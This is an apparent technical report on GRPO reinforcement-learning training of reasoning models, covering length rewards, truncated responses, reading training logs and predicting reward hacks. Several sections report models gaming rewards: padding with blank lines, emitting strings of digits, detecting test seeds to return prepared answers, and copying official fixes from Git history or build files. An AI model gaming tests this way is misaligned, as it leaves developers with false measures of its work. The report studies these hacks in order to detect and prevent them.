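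The trillion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after self-distillation and 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning. Much of the removed text was therefore probably unnecessary. The fine-tuning also reset numerical errors that had built up between the training and sampling software, so shorter reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

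### When the reward depends on length

The reward ignored length in all of these runs, but a model rewarded for length can simply pad its responses. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small vision-language models (about 3 or 4 billion parameters) to answer questions about charts. Besides rewards for the answer and other parts of the task, a response earned one point if it was between 150 and 400 tokens long, a range meant to encourage enough reasoning without overthinking.

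Some models reached the length target by adding blank lines or repeating the same step. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since a response with 90 useful tokens can earn the point by adding 60 line breaks. Sinha and colleagues saw this padding early in training, particularly in small models that didn't reliably write out their reasoning, and warn that it can cause a collapse that the model never recovers from.

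The length reward changed in two ways. A response now earned half a point at 100 tokens and the full point above 150, so a model that wrote short responses could earn some reward by making them modestly longer. A response with more than five line breaks in a row got no length reward. The second rule catches only one kind of filler, and a model could still pad a response by repeating a step in ordinary sentences.

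A reward for short responses can also fail. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that target, so a 25-character summary scored −5. The responses filled the 256-token limit with random numbers instead of getting shorter.

The behavior that the post calls reward hacking earned a poor score. A string of 256 digits gets −236, while even a 100-character sentence gets −80. Switching to digits may still have helped a model that was already generating up to the 256-token limit. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, while 256 tokens of English are roughly 1,000 characters and would score about −980. The model could have improved its reward at first and then become stuck. Once all eight responses to a post had the same length, every advantage was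 zero and only the KL penalty still affected training.

### Tests for padding

The simplest check is to plot the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. If only the wrong answers keep growing, the loss formula is a likely cause. A developer can also track response length on a fixed set of questions that the model answers reliably at the start of training. Keeping the set fixed avoids the possible problem with Ring-Zero's measurement. Growth on these questions is at least wasteful, even if the added text is sensible checking.

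Comparing models by the length of their correct answers can mislead in a similar way, because a stronger model solves harder problems that need more reasoning. Tang and colleagues therefore counted tokens only on AIME problems that their model and four others all solved. Their model used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as any of the others.

Accuracy at a fixed length shows more directly how much extra tokens help. If a later checkpoint is more accurate than an earlier one under the same token budget, the improvement doesn't depend on writing more. If it is more accurate only with a larger budget, the added length probably helps. In its last training stage, Ring-Zero learned three modes, each with its own length limit and prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. HMMT is a harder American school competition.

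| Mode | Mean tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| High | 20,817 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 78.4 |

Going from low to medium adds 22 points on AIME 2026. Going from medium to high more than doubles the number of tokens and adds another 0.6 points on AIME, but 4.3 points on HMMT. Extra length can be mostly wasted on one set of problems and useful on another, so a developer should run this test at several levels of difficulty.

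A repetition rate, such as the share of word sequences that have already appeared in the response, can detect copied steps and blank lines but not fluent, pointless text. It is safer as a measurement than as part of the reward, because the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

Length and accuracy rising together is not enough to show that the added length is useful. In one of He and colleagues' mathematics runs, length jumped at around steps 300 and 400, and test accuracy improved noticeably at the same points, which is consistent with useful growth. Liu and colleagues also saw both rise when they trained a mathematics-focused version of Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO. That run alone would have suggested that the model was learning to think longer, but training with Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length without losing the accuracy.

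## Setting a length limit and scoring cut-off responses

Every training run caps the length of a response, because long responses use more memory and hold up the rest of the batch. Generation stops at the limit, often in the middle of the reasoning. The answer matcher then finds no final answer, so a sound solution that needed another 500 tokens usually gets the same score as a wrong one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a first run on Countdown in which a 256-token limit cut off every response. All the responses scored the same, so every advantage was zero and the reward stayed flat, although neither the reward function nor the algorithm was at fault. By the third version, which had a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of responses hit the limit and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3.

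A limit that cuts off only some responses is easier to overlook, because the model still learns. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens to save computation. About a tenth of the responses hit that limit at first, and fewer did later. The paper suggests that the limit may exert an "implicit selection pressure" against very long responses.

### Solving more or finishing more

A team at the company Skywork AI worked out what a model can gain by adapting to the limit. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, split the average reward into two factors. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the average reward on a question is

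$$P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

The model can therefore raise its reward by finishing more often, even if it doesn't solve problems any better. Suppose it finishes 60% of its responses and 60% of those are correct, for an average reward of 0.36. If it shortens its reasoning and finishes 90% of its responses, but only 50% of those are correct, the average rises to 0.45.

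The team saw this in its own training. A limit of 8K tokens initially cut off about 40% of responses. Over the first 100 steps, training accuracy rose mainly because the model finished more often, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply and began to recover only later. The model wasn't necessarily reasoning worse, since the finished responses now included answers to harder problems that the limit used to cut off. But someone watching only overall accuracy could have mistaken the early rise for progress in mathematics.

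*DeepSeek-R1* reports a jump in R1-Zero's accuracy at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Much of this jump may also be due to the model finishing more of its responses. Learning a new way to reason normally takes many updates, so a jump right at the switch suggests the old limit was cutting off solutions the model could already complete. Comparing the share of truncated responses just before and after the switch would be the best way to test this explanation.

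### Three ways to score a truncated response

The simplest rule is to score a truncated response as wrong. The *DAPO* team objected that this can punish sound reasoning purely for its length and confuse the model about which reasoning is valid. It tried two alternatives. Overlong filtering leaves truncated responses out of the loss, so that training neither rewards nor punishes them. Soft overlong punishment instead lowers the reward gradually as a response of length *L* approaches the limit:

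$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < L \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The team set the limit, *L*max, to 20,480 tokens and the punishment interval, *L*cache, to 4,096, so the punishment begins at 16,384 tokens. They added the punishment to the usual reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A correct answer that ends at the limit scores 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. A truncated response scores −2.

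Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. Adding overlong filtering raised the score to 36%, a looser clip setting to 38%, and soft punishment to 41%. The team added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the three-point gain from soft punishment is its effect with the other two already in place. A different order might have given different gains. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so three points is about one problem.

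The next table applies the rules to a group of eight responses, of which three are correct, two are wrong and three are truncated. All five finished responses are shorter than 16,384 tokens. Filtering has two columns because the group's mean and standard deviation can include or exclude the truncated responses.

| Response | Number | Scored as wrong | Filtered, average over all eight | Filtered, average over the five finished | Soft punishment |
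|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +0.82 | +1.23 |
| Wrong | 2 | −0.77 | −0.77 | −1.22 | −0.28 |
| Truncated | 3 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 | −1.04 |

Soft punishment moves most of the penalty from wrong answers to unfinished ones. A hasty wrong guess gets an advantage of −0.28, while a careful attempt that runs out of space gets −1.04. DeepSeek's two-part reward can have a similar effect without any length term. A response cut off inside its think block has no closing tag, so it loses both the accuracy point and the format point. Correct, wrong and truncated responses then score 2, 1 and 0, with advantages of +1.15, 0 and −1.15.

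The difference is larger when the model can't solve the question. If the five finished answers were all wrong, soft punishment would give each of them an advantage of +0.77 and each truncated response −1.29, which trains the model to stop in time but not to solve the problem. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding groups without a correct answer, but a run that uses soft punishment without that filter would still reinforce wrong answers for finishing.

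### When running on costs nothing

Filtering removes the direct penalty for never finishing. In *VL Norm*, He and colleagues (a different team from Skywork's) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown using the full *DAPO* system with filtering, with soft punishment, or with neither. Filtering produced the longest responses and did not improve accuracy. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found that filtering made responses grow rapidly in *UloRL*, a Tencent project with limits of up to 128K tokens. They went back to giving truncated responses a reward of 0.

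He and colleagues at Skywork tested both versions of filtering on one of DeepSeek's distilled models, with a limit of 8K tokens. When they left truncated responses out of the group average, accuracy among finished responses rose, as they had hoped, but the share of truncated responses also rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. When they included truncated responses in the average, the results were between those of the first version and those of a run without filtering.

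The table suggests why it matters which responses the average includes. When it includes all eight, the advantages of the five finished responses add up to +2.32, so the model is still rewarded for finishing. When it includes only the finished responses, their advantages add up to zero. The model then learns to prefer correct answers to wrong ones but gets no credit for reaching an answer.

*EasyPPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. Excluding truncated responses from both networks' training drove the truncation rate towards 100%. The most stable of the three options was to exclude them from the model's own updates but still train the second network on them. Otherwise, that network learns to predict the reward of only the responses that finish, so its baseline no longer reflects the risk of not finishing.

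The Skywork team calls the rising truncation "a form of reward hacking". By this report's definitions, it is closer to a training artifact, because the average reward over all responses fell and the flaw was in the loss. But accuracy among finished responses rose, and a model could raise that figure by hitting the length limit on every problem it can't solve. A developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the run was a success.

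The best argument for filtering is stability. In Open R1's plain GRPO runs, response length rose sharply midway through training, and the team suspected that truncated responses were the cause. lewtun then tested filtering, which Open R1 calls masking, on runs that reused each batch of responses four times. These runs had been unstable and became mostly stable with filtering. A few days later, lewtun called filtering essential to stability. The log doesn't establish that, because other changes also helped, including dropping the KL penalty or replacing the reference copy every 100 steps.

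Even with filtering, the model still wrote some endless responses that earned no reward. In one, about dwarves choosing teacups, it wrote four orderly numbered steps and then a long chain of unrelated word fragments joined by hyphens. Reusing each batch four times made training about 1.5 times as fast, but the share of truncated responses grew to around 10% before declining, and certain prompts produced gibberish. This isn't reward hacking, since the gibberish earned no reward. But because filtering kept those responses out of the loss, training could not directly discourage them.

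In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze objects on principle to filtering out overlong responses. Kalomaze argues that users of the finished model receive these responses too, so training that ignores them optimises for conditions that differ from real use.

DeepCoder is a 14-billion-parameter programming model trained with filtering and a limit of 32K tokens. It scored 57.9% on LiveCodeBench at that limit and 60.6% with 64K tokens, and the model card *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* credits filtering for its ability to use the extra room. With only 16K tokens, its score dropped to 45.6% because the limit often cut off its responses, a weakness that kalomaze's argument would predict. The card compares DeepCoder with the model it started from, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effects of the other training changes.

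A compromise is to filter only some truncated responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on programming models, never filters those already judged incorrect or those whose last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before them, and it filters only a set proportion of the rest. Filtering every truncated response improved performance quickly but then led to a decline, while the selective rule was more stable and ended with better performance. However, filtering 30% of the eligible responses made length grow about as fast as filtering all of them. The repetition test would also miss gibberish like Open R1's, which never repeats itself exactly.

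### How harsh a soft punishment should be

Soft punishment had the opposite effect in the *VL Norm* comparison, where it gave the shortest responses. He and colleagues say this limited both exploration and accuracy. But their version was much harsher than *DAPO*'s. With a limit of 3,072 tokens and a punishment interval of 2,048, the punishment would start at 1,024 tokens by *DAPO*'s formula, a third of the way to the limit, whereas *DAPO*'s starts four-fifths of the way.

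The scale of the correctness reward also matters. *VL Norm* scored right and wrong answers 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, which halves the gap between them but leaves the length punishment unchanged. A correct answer that ends exactly at the limit then scores 0, the same as a short wrong one. The result is therefore better evidence against an early, heavy punishment than against *DAPO*'s settings.

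Soft punishment may not help much either. Du and colleagues found that it performed about as well as scoring truncated responses as wrong, and they chose the simpler rule. Only *DAPO* reports a gain from soft punishment, of about one AIME problem.

### Raising the limit in stages

Many groups start with a short limit and raise it later, mainly to save computation. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScaleR*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with a limit of 8K tokens for 1,040 steps, then 16K until step 1,520, then 24K. The run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours. They estimate that repeating DeepSeek's settings on a model of this size, with a limit of at least 32K and about 8,000 steps, would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. Only part of the saving comes from the shorter limits, because the team also used fewer steps and started with a model that could already reason.

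DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 33% after the 8K stage, 38% after the 16K stage and 43% at the end, according to the DeepCoder card from the same group. (DeepScaleR's own card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, gives 43% for the end of the 16K stage but 38% for the start of the next one.) The model scored 22.9% at the start of the 8K stage, although the distilled model it started from scores 28.8% in the card's final evaluation. The short limit probably cut off some of its answers, so part of the ten-point gain in the first stage may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

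Tang and colleagues started *Ring-Zero* with a limit of 4K tokens and doubled it every 800 steps until it reached 64K. DeepScaleR's schedule is similar but has a different effect, because it starts from a distilled model rather than a base model. A base model's responses are short at first, so a low limit cuts off few of them, and later increases allow them to get longer. A distilled model already writes long traces, so a low limit forces it to shorten them before it can earn much reward.

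That shortening need not do lasting harm. In another Skywork experiment, He and colleagues compared a run with a fixed 16K limit to one that began at 8K and switched to 16K at step 540. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the staged run saved around 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. After its 8K stage, the team's main mathematics model averaged 5,400 tokens per response under a 32K limit, compared with about 12,500 for the distilled model, with similar accuracy. Length and accuracy both rose in the later stages.

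*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports less favourable results: training distilled models with a limit of 8,192 tokens improved token efficiency by 71% but hurt performance disproportionately on harder tests such as AIME. The limit cut off more than 45% of responses at first and more than 10% after 200 steps. Skywork's longer first stage may have given its model more time to adapt, though differences in training data could also explain the disagreement. Either way, developers who use a short first stage should test the model on hard problems with a generous limit before moving on.

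### Choosing a limit

A limit needs to be well above the average response length, because a few responses are always much longer than the rest. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two examples. Light-R1, another open reproduction, had a limit of 24K tokens, and its responses settled at about 9K. *DAPO* began penalizing long responses only at 16K tokens, and its responses settled at about 5K.

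Du and colleagues tested four length limits on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that could already reason at length. The table shows accuracy in percent. BeyondAIME is a harder set of competition-style problems.

| Limit in training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.9 | 50.7 |
| 32K | 73.5 | 52.3 |
| 64K | 79.9 | 58.5 |
| 96K | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| 128K | 82.8 | 60.2 |

Doubling the limit from 32K to 64K added about 6 points on each test, and doubling it again added 2 or 3. But *Ring-Zero* reports that going from 16K to 32K nearly doubled response length for only slightly more reward. The starting models probably explain much of this difference. Du and colleagues' model already performed well with 32K tokens and gained little from more training at that length, whereas the *Ring-Zero* comparison used a base model that was still learning to reason. Evaluating the current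 model with more tokens, without further training, takes little compute and helps show whether a higher limit is worthwhile. If accuracy rises, the training limit is probably cutting off useful work.

The best way to treat truncated responses may also depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes an Nvidia model for mathematics and programming, reports that filtering helped in an 8K stage but hurt in the final 32K stage. Without filtering in the final stage, the model wrote shorter responses and still did better, particularly on programming. This is plausible because a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while a response still unfinished after 32K tokens is more likely to be stuck.

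The Skywork team, by contrast, found that filtering in the 8K stage brought no benefit once the model could use 32K tokens, and it left filtering out of its final training. The two teams started from different models, so neither result shows whether a new run should filter.

For most runs, the safest choice seems to be setting a limit that cuts off only a few percent of responses and scoring those as wrong. If memory or cost forces a lower limit, or if training becomes unstable, filtering out truncated responses is worth trying, but the group average should still include them. The developer should then track the share of truncated responses alongside accuracy, and stop filtering if that share keeps rising.

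## Reading a training log for hacks, bugs and collapse

A training log records averages over each batch of responses, such as reward and length. Developers tend to watch the reward most closely, but it can rise because of better reasoning, a hack or a bug. The other curves help narrow down the cause, and reading a few saved responses is often enough to identify it.

### What the curves measure

Hugging Face's documentation page *GRPO Trainer* defines the roughly twenty quantities that TRL logs. They include the mean of each reward component and the components' weighted sum. The separate curves matter because a model can raise the sum by learning only the format. Open R1's first runs gave format a weight of 0.2, so going from no correct tags to all correct tags added as much reward as solving another 20% of the problems. TRL also logs the spread of the rewards, which can give early warning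 of a hack. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found that the spread within groups peaked just as a planted hack took off.

Mean length can be computed over all responses or only over those that ended on their own. If only the first rises, the growth comes from responses that run into the length limit. In TRL, "clipped_ratio" is the share of responses cut off. The similarly named "clip_ratio" is the share of tokens affected by the clip in the loss, which is unrelated to length.

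Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 0.69 when the model is evenly split between two tokens, and 0.06 when it gives one of them 99% probability. At very low entropy, the responses to a question are nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare. If a run excludes truncated responses from the loss, TRL also excludes them from the entropy, so gibberish like Open R1's would not affect the entropy curve.

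KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its reference copy. TRL logs it only when the run uses a KL penalty, and the value returns to zero each time the developer replaces the reference copy with the current model.

The held-out score is accuracy on problems outside the training set, and it is noisy when the test is small. If a model solves 20% of AIME's 30 problems and the developer samples one answer to each, the standard error can be as high as 7 points. For a model that solves 75% of MATH-500, it is at most 2 points. Even with 64 answers per AIME problem, Hugging Face's scores for DeepSeek's six distilled models differed by 2 to 7 points from the scores DeepSeek reported.

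### Open R1's answer parser

In Open R1's public log from April 2025, the team recorded its mistakes as it found them. The first entry, on 1 April, describes a serious bug in the accuracy reward. The answer parser expected LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, and failed on reference answers written as plain numbers, such as "6". When parsing failed, the reward function returned 1, so every response to that question got full marks for accuracy.

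All the responses in a group share one reference answer, so they all got the same accuracy reward of 1, which had no effect on their advantages. The bug therefore didn't teach the model to give wrong answers, but the affected questions could train it only on format. The bug also made the reward curve start too high and understate progress. Suppose the parser fails on 40% of the references and the model solves half of the other problems. The logged accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the model improves and solves 60% of the other problems, the logged accuracy rises only to 0.76.

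By the definitions used here, this was a bug and not a hack, because nothing the model wrote could affect whether the parser could read the reference.

*Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025), submitted on 31 March, made the parser handle plain numbers and corrected the order of the arguments in the function that compares answers. If the parser can't read a reference, the function now returns no reward value, which removes the example from the loss. lewtun warned that the old default produced "spurious reward curves", with high accuracy at the start only because the parser couldn't read the references. The fix also added a test that checks that wrong answers earn no reward, which the old code failed.

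A user had reported trouble 19 days earlier, in Lynnzake's *Fail to parse gold solution* (2025). The starting reward was another clue. Evaluating the untrained model with separate code gives an independent estimate of where the accuracy curve should begin. If the logged accuracy at step 0 is far from that estimate, training can't have caused the gap.

### Rising reward and falling test scores

With the parser fixed, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. Accuracy and response length rose, and training looked fairly stable at first. By 4 April, plain GRPO had proved unstable, and lewtun found the share of cut-off responses "very handy" for spotting runs that were going wrong. On 9 April, lewtun noted that the MATH-500 score levelled off and fell rather early.

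Two days later, the team had a steadier setup that used no KL penalty and filtered out truncated responses. The team trained on about 20,000 problems drawn at random from Big-Math. The reward went up, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 improved at first and then declined. Noise could explain a small dip on AIME, but it is less likely to explain a decline on both tests.

The team suspected that the training problems were too easy or too different from the test problems. To test the first idea, they removed the easier levels of Big-Math step by step. As expected, the harder subsets gave lower rewards and longer responses, but test scores were better and declined less. The run on the hardest subset was still in progress, and its scores had dipped slightly. To test the second idea, the team switched to *DAPO*'s problems, which come from competitive mathematics. The reward and both test scores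 then rose together.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain how easy problems could do harm. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −3.87 and each correct one gets +0.26. Training on such questions mostly removes rare mistakes on problems the model can already solve. Habits that help on these questions, such as settling quickly on a standard method, may hurt performance on competition problems.

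On this evidence, the declining test scores look like a side effect. The reward depended only on the training problems, so performance on harder ones could drift. A hack could produce the same curves if the model had learned to write wrong answers that the matcher accepts. The success with *DAPO*'s data doesn't rule this out, because its answers are all integers and a matcher is less likely to misjudge them. The harder subsets of Big-Math are better evidence for the team's explanation, since they kept the same source of problems. High-scoring responses from the declining run would show which explanation is right, but the log doesn't include any.

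None of the main problems in this log, including the gibberish in overlong responses, is a clear reward hack.

### Patterns that point to a cause

The next table gives the usual pattern for each cause. Few runs will match a row exactly.

| Cause | Reward | Length and share cut off | Entropy and KL | Held-out score | Check that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | Rises, sometimes abruptly | Often changes sharply in either direction | Entropy may fall as responses become alike | Flat or falling, unless the test has the same flaw | Read the highest-scoring responses |
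| Bug in the reward code | Implausible from the first step, or stuck at one value | Often normal | Often normal | Doesn't match the reward | Run known right and wrong answers through the code |
| Over-training | Keeps rising | Often steady | KL may climb slowly | Rises, then falls | Train on harder or better-matched problems |
| Numerical collapse | Crashes | May jump to the limit | Entropy nears zero or shoots up | Crashes | Compare token probabilities in the training and sampling software |

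The held-out score separates a hack from real progress only if the model can't also hack the held-out test. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training on programming tasks, found the same kinds of cheating in training and on two benchmarks. On one benchmark task, the model found the official fix in the project's Git history and copied it. When this happens, the reward and the benchmark score can both rise while the model learns little about programming.

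### One function for three jobs

In many open GRPO projects, a single function extracts the answer, computes the reward and reports the accuracy, so an error in it affects training and measurement in the same way. A small public testbed separates these three steps to show how much their results can differ. It trains Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with eight responses to each problem.

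In the first run, the model earned reward only for putting its answer inside tags. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Wrong answers earned no more than right ones, so the loss of accuracy is best described as a side effect of a reward that didn't measure it. About four-fifths of the loss came in the first 20 steps, while the model was still learning to use the tags. The model may have learned to skip the calculation to reach the tags quickly, but the averages alone can't confirm that.

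A reward weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format avoided the problem. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325, and the share of responses in the right format rose from 0.390 to 0.838.

The testbed then compared three ways of extracting an answer from the same 500 responses. A language model that had agreed with a person on 48 of 50 examples identified each response's actual final answer. Based on those answers, 28.0% of the responses were correct.

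| Extractor | What counts as correct | Measured accuracy (%) | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The right number appears anywhere | 38.4 | 57 | 5 |
| Last number | The last number is right | 26.6 | 5 | 12 |
| Strict tag | The number inside the answer tags is right | 9.2 | 2 | 96 |

Gains under the strict extractor, which resembles the rule in Open-Reasoner-Zero, are also the easiest to mistake for progress in reasoning. When this extractor supplied the reward, measured accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. Accuracy by the last-number rule was 0.282 at the end, compared with 0.265 for an untrained model, so most of the apparent gain came from more responses having correct tags.

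The sampling method can change the result. The model trained with the last-number reward improved from 0.265 to 0.325 when it sampled its answers at random, as in training. When it always chose the most probable token, it solved 32% of 50 test problems, down from 46% before training. That drop is only seven problems in a single run, so it may not recur. The extractor errors are better established, because they follow from how each rule works.

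A developer should therefore score some responses with a checker that plays no part in the reward. This is simple on Countdown, since a program can evaluate the expression and confirm that it uses the given numbers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment built this way. The model can solve the number puzzle or tamper with the code that tests its solution, and a separate check measures whether the solution is right. When the test-based reward exceeds the true accuracy, the gap shows how often the model is cheating.

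### Does a KL penalty keep training stable?

The public logs show conflicting results for the KL penalty, which is supposed to stop a model from drifting into nonsense. Open R1's runs were steadier without it, which surprised lewtun. When Tang and colleagues removed it from a *Ring-Zero* run, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. The table compares these two setups with the one in Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, which describes the training of a programming model of the same name.

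| | Open R1 | *Ring-Zero*, first stage | NousCoder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base model, 7 billion parameters | Base model, 104 billion parameters | Qwen3-14B, which could already reason |
| KL weight | 0.001 or 0 | 0.0001 or 0 | Positive or 0 |
| Reference copy replaced | Every 100 steps | Every 400 steps | Not reported |
| Updates from each batch | Each response used once in the stable runs | 16 | 4 |
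| Without the penalty | Steadier | Crashed | Reward rose noticeably for the first time |

The crash in *Ring-Zero* began with a small numerical mismatch. Most large runs use one program to generate responses and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for a token with a probability of 0.5, but it doubles the probability of a token that started at 0.001. *Ring-Zero*'s loss strengthens rare tokens by letting their weight grow up to five times, because a base model seldom writes the reasoning the team wanted. Without the KL penalty, the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing until training failed.

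Open R1's runs without a penalty stayed stable under easier conditions, with each response used for only one round of updates. When the team reused responses, training without the penalty became unstable too. The comparison runs were also short, at roughly 600 steps. One of *Ring-Zero*'s runs, which lacked a correction for the gap between the two programs, took about 800 steps to collapse. A reader of Open R1's log asked whether the stable setting would stay stable over a longer run, and lewtun didn't know.

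The penalty can also cause trouble of its own. TRL and *Ring-Zero* both estimate the KL divergence at each token as

$$r - \ln r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{current}}}$$

If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.001, the KL estimate is 5.2, but if the two probabilities are swapped, it is 493. The model rarely writes a token to which it gives such a low probability, but a long response contains thousands of tokens. With Open R1's weight of 0.001, that single token adds a penalty of 0.49, which is comparable to a typical advantage. With *Ring-Zero*'s weight, it adds 0.05. In Open R1's runs the KL estimate diverged at some point, and replacing the reference copy every 100 steps helped. This fits the explanation, since a recent copy's probabilities seldom differ so much from the current model's, but the log isn't a direct test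 of it.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues dropped the penalty in the second stage, after fine-tuning had reset the accumulated numerical errors, and training stayed stable. They also corrected for the gap directly by using the probabilities from both programs in the loss. TRL now applies this kind of correction by default when it generates responses with separate software, and its default KL weight is 0.

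Starting without a penalty therefore seems reasonable for a small run that uses each response once. A penalty is more necessary if the run reuses responses or strengthens rare tokens. In either case, the developer should log the gap between the two programs' probabilities, because it can reveal this kind of collapse before the reward crashes.

### What open programming runs disclosed

Luo, Tan and colleagues at Agentica and Together AI released DeepCoder's training logs, data and code. They found that several popular collections of programming problems had flawed or missing tests. Because the tests decide the reward, this gave misleading rewards and destabilised training. They kept only problems whose official solution passed every test, which removes tests that reject correct programs but not tests that accept wrong ones.

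DeepCoder's reward was 1 only if a program passed all the tests sampled for the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this stops the model from printing memorised answers to the public tests. Open R1's reward for programming contests is instead the share of tests passed. If 4 of a problem's 10 tests are public, a program that prints those four answers gets 0.4 under Open R1's rule and 0 under DeepCoder's. A wrong program that passes every test still gets 1 under DeepCoder's rule.

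Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview* reports that when the team added a bonus for high entropy, a common way to keep a model exploring, entropy often grew exponentially until training collapsed. This was a training artifact that came from the bonus term in the loss and did not involve the test-based reward. The team removed both the bonus and the KL penalty.

Nous Research trained NousCoder-14B on the same 24,000 problems and also published its curves. Wrong solutions were consistently longer than right ones, and the difference grew during training until responses reached the length limit. The team suspected that length bias in the loss was the cause and tried three formulas, two of which give every token equal weight. The curves were nearly identical, so dividing by length was probably not the main cause in this run. Harder problems may lead to both longer attempts and more failures. The run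 also filtered out truncated responses, so the model was not penalized for running past the limit.

The same team describes a low-compute test for a new setup. It picked 64 problems that the starting model solved sometimes but not always, and trained only on those. If the code and settings work, the reward should soon rise clearly. A failure is harder to notice on the full dataset, partly because the starting model already solved about 10,000 of the problems every time.

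These accounts of DeepCoder and NousCoder describe no hacks caught during training, which is weak evidence that none occurred. The lack of reported hacks may also reflect the models used, since EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that Qwen models learned to hack programming tasks very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

### Reading the responses

A log of averages can't show how a response earned its reward. A program that solves the problem and one that recognises the tests both receive a reward of 1, so the reward curve is the same in either case.

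*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides the best public measurement of how often bug fixes that pass their tests are still wrong. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open programming model, was fine-tuned on 5,016 publicly released records of an agent fixing bugs. Its developers kept each record because the agent's fix passed the tests, so the tests served as the reward. Rajan compared 873 of these fixes with the official ones by running both on the same inputs, and 19.4% behaved differently on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong. Including every fix that either this model or a second one judged wrong raises the figure to 10.5%. No person checked the models' labels.

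One of these fixes detected the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. Another skipped the exact case being tested. Both are clear hacks. Others may be ordinary mistakes, such as a fix that loaded only 400 of 589 components. All of them passed the tests, and outsiders could find them only because the developers released the full records.

Saved responses also make simpler failures easier to diagnose. In the run described in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, the responses filled up with random numbers, but the curves alone would also have been consistent with careful reasoning cut off at the length limit.

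*Maco-RL* reports that training records showed the model also copying finished code from leftover build files. The developers then deleted those files and the parts of the Git history that exposed the fixes, and protected the test files from changes.

Reading responses at random is an inefficient way to find a rare hack. If 1% of responses contain it, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. A better start is to read rewarded responses to questions the model usually fails. Legitimate successes are rare on these questions, so hacks make up a larger share of the rewarded responses. GRPO also gives rewarded responses to these questions its largest advantages. The shortest and longest rewarded responses are worth reading next, along with any from just before and after a sudden change in a training curve.

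## Predicting which hacks will appear

GRPO can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has produced it. Before training begins, developers can therefore roughly predict which hacks will appear, based on how often the starting model produces each one, how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, and how many responses the run will generate.

### How a rare behaviour spreads

Suppose a hack is the only way to earn reward on a question. The table shows how the advantages in a group of 16 change as the hack becomes more common.

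| Responses with the hack | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other response | Total advantage of the hacked responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

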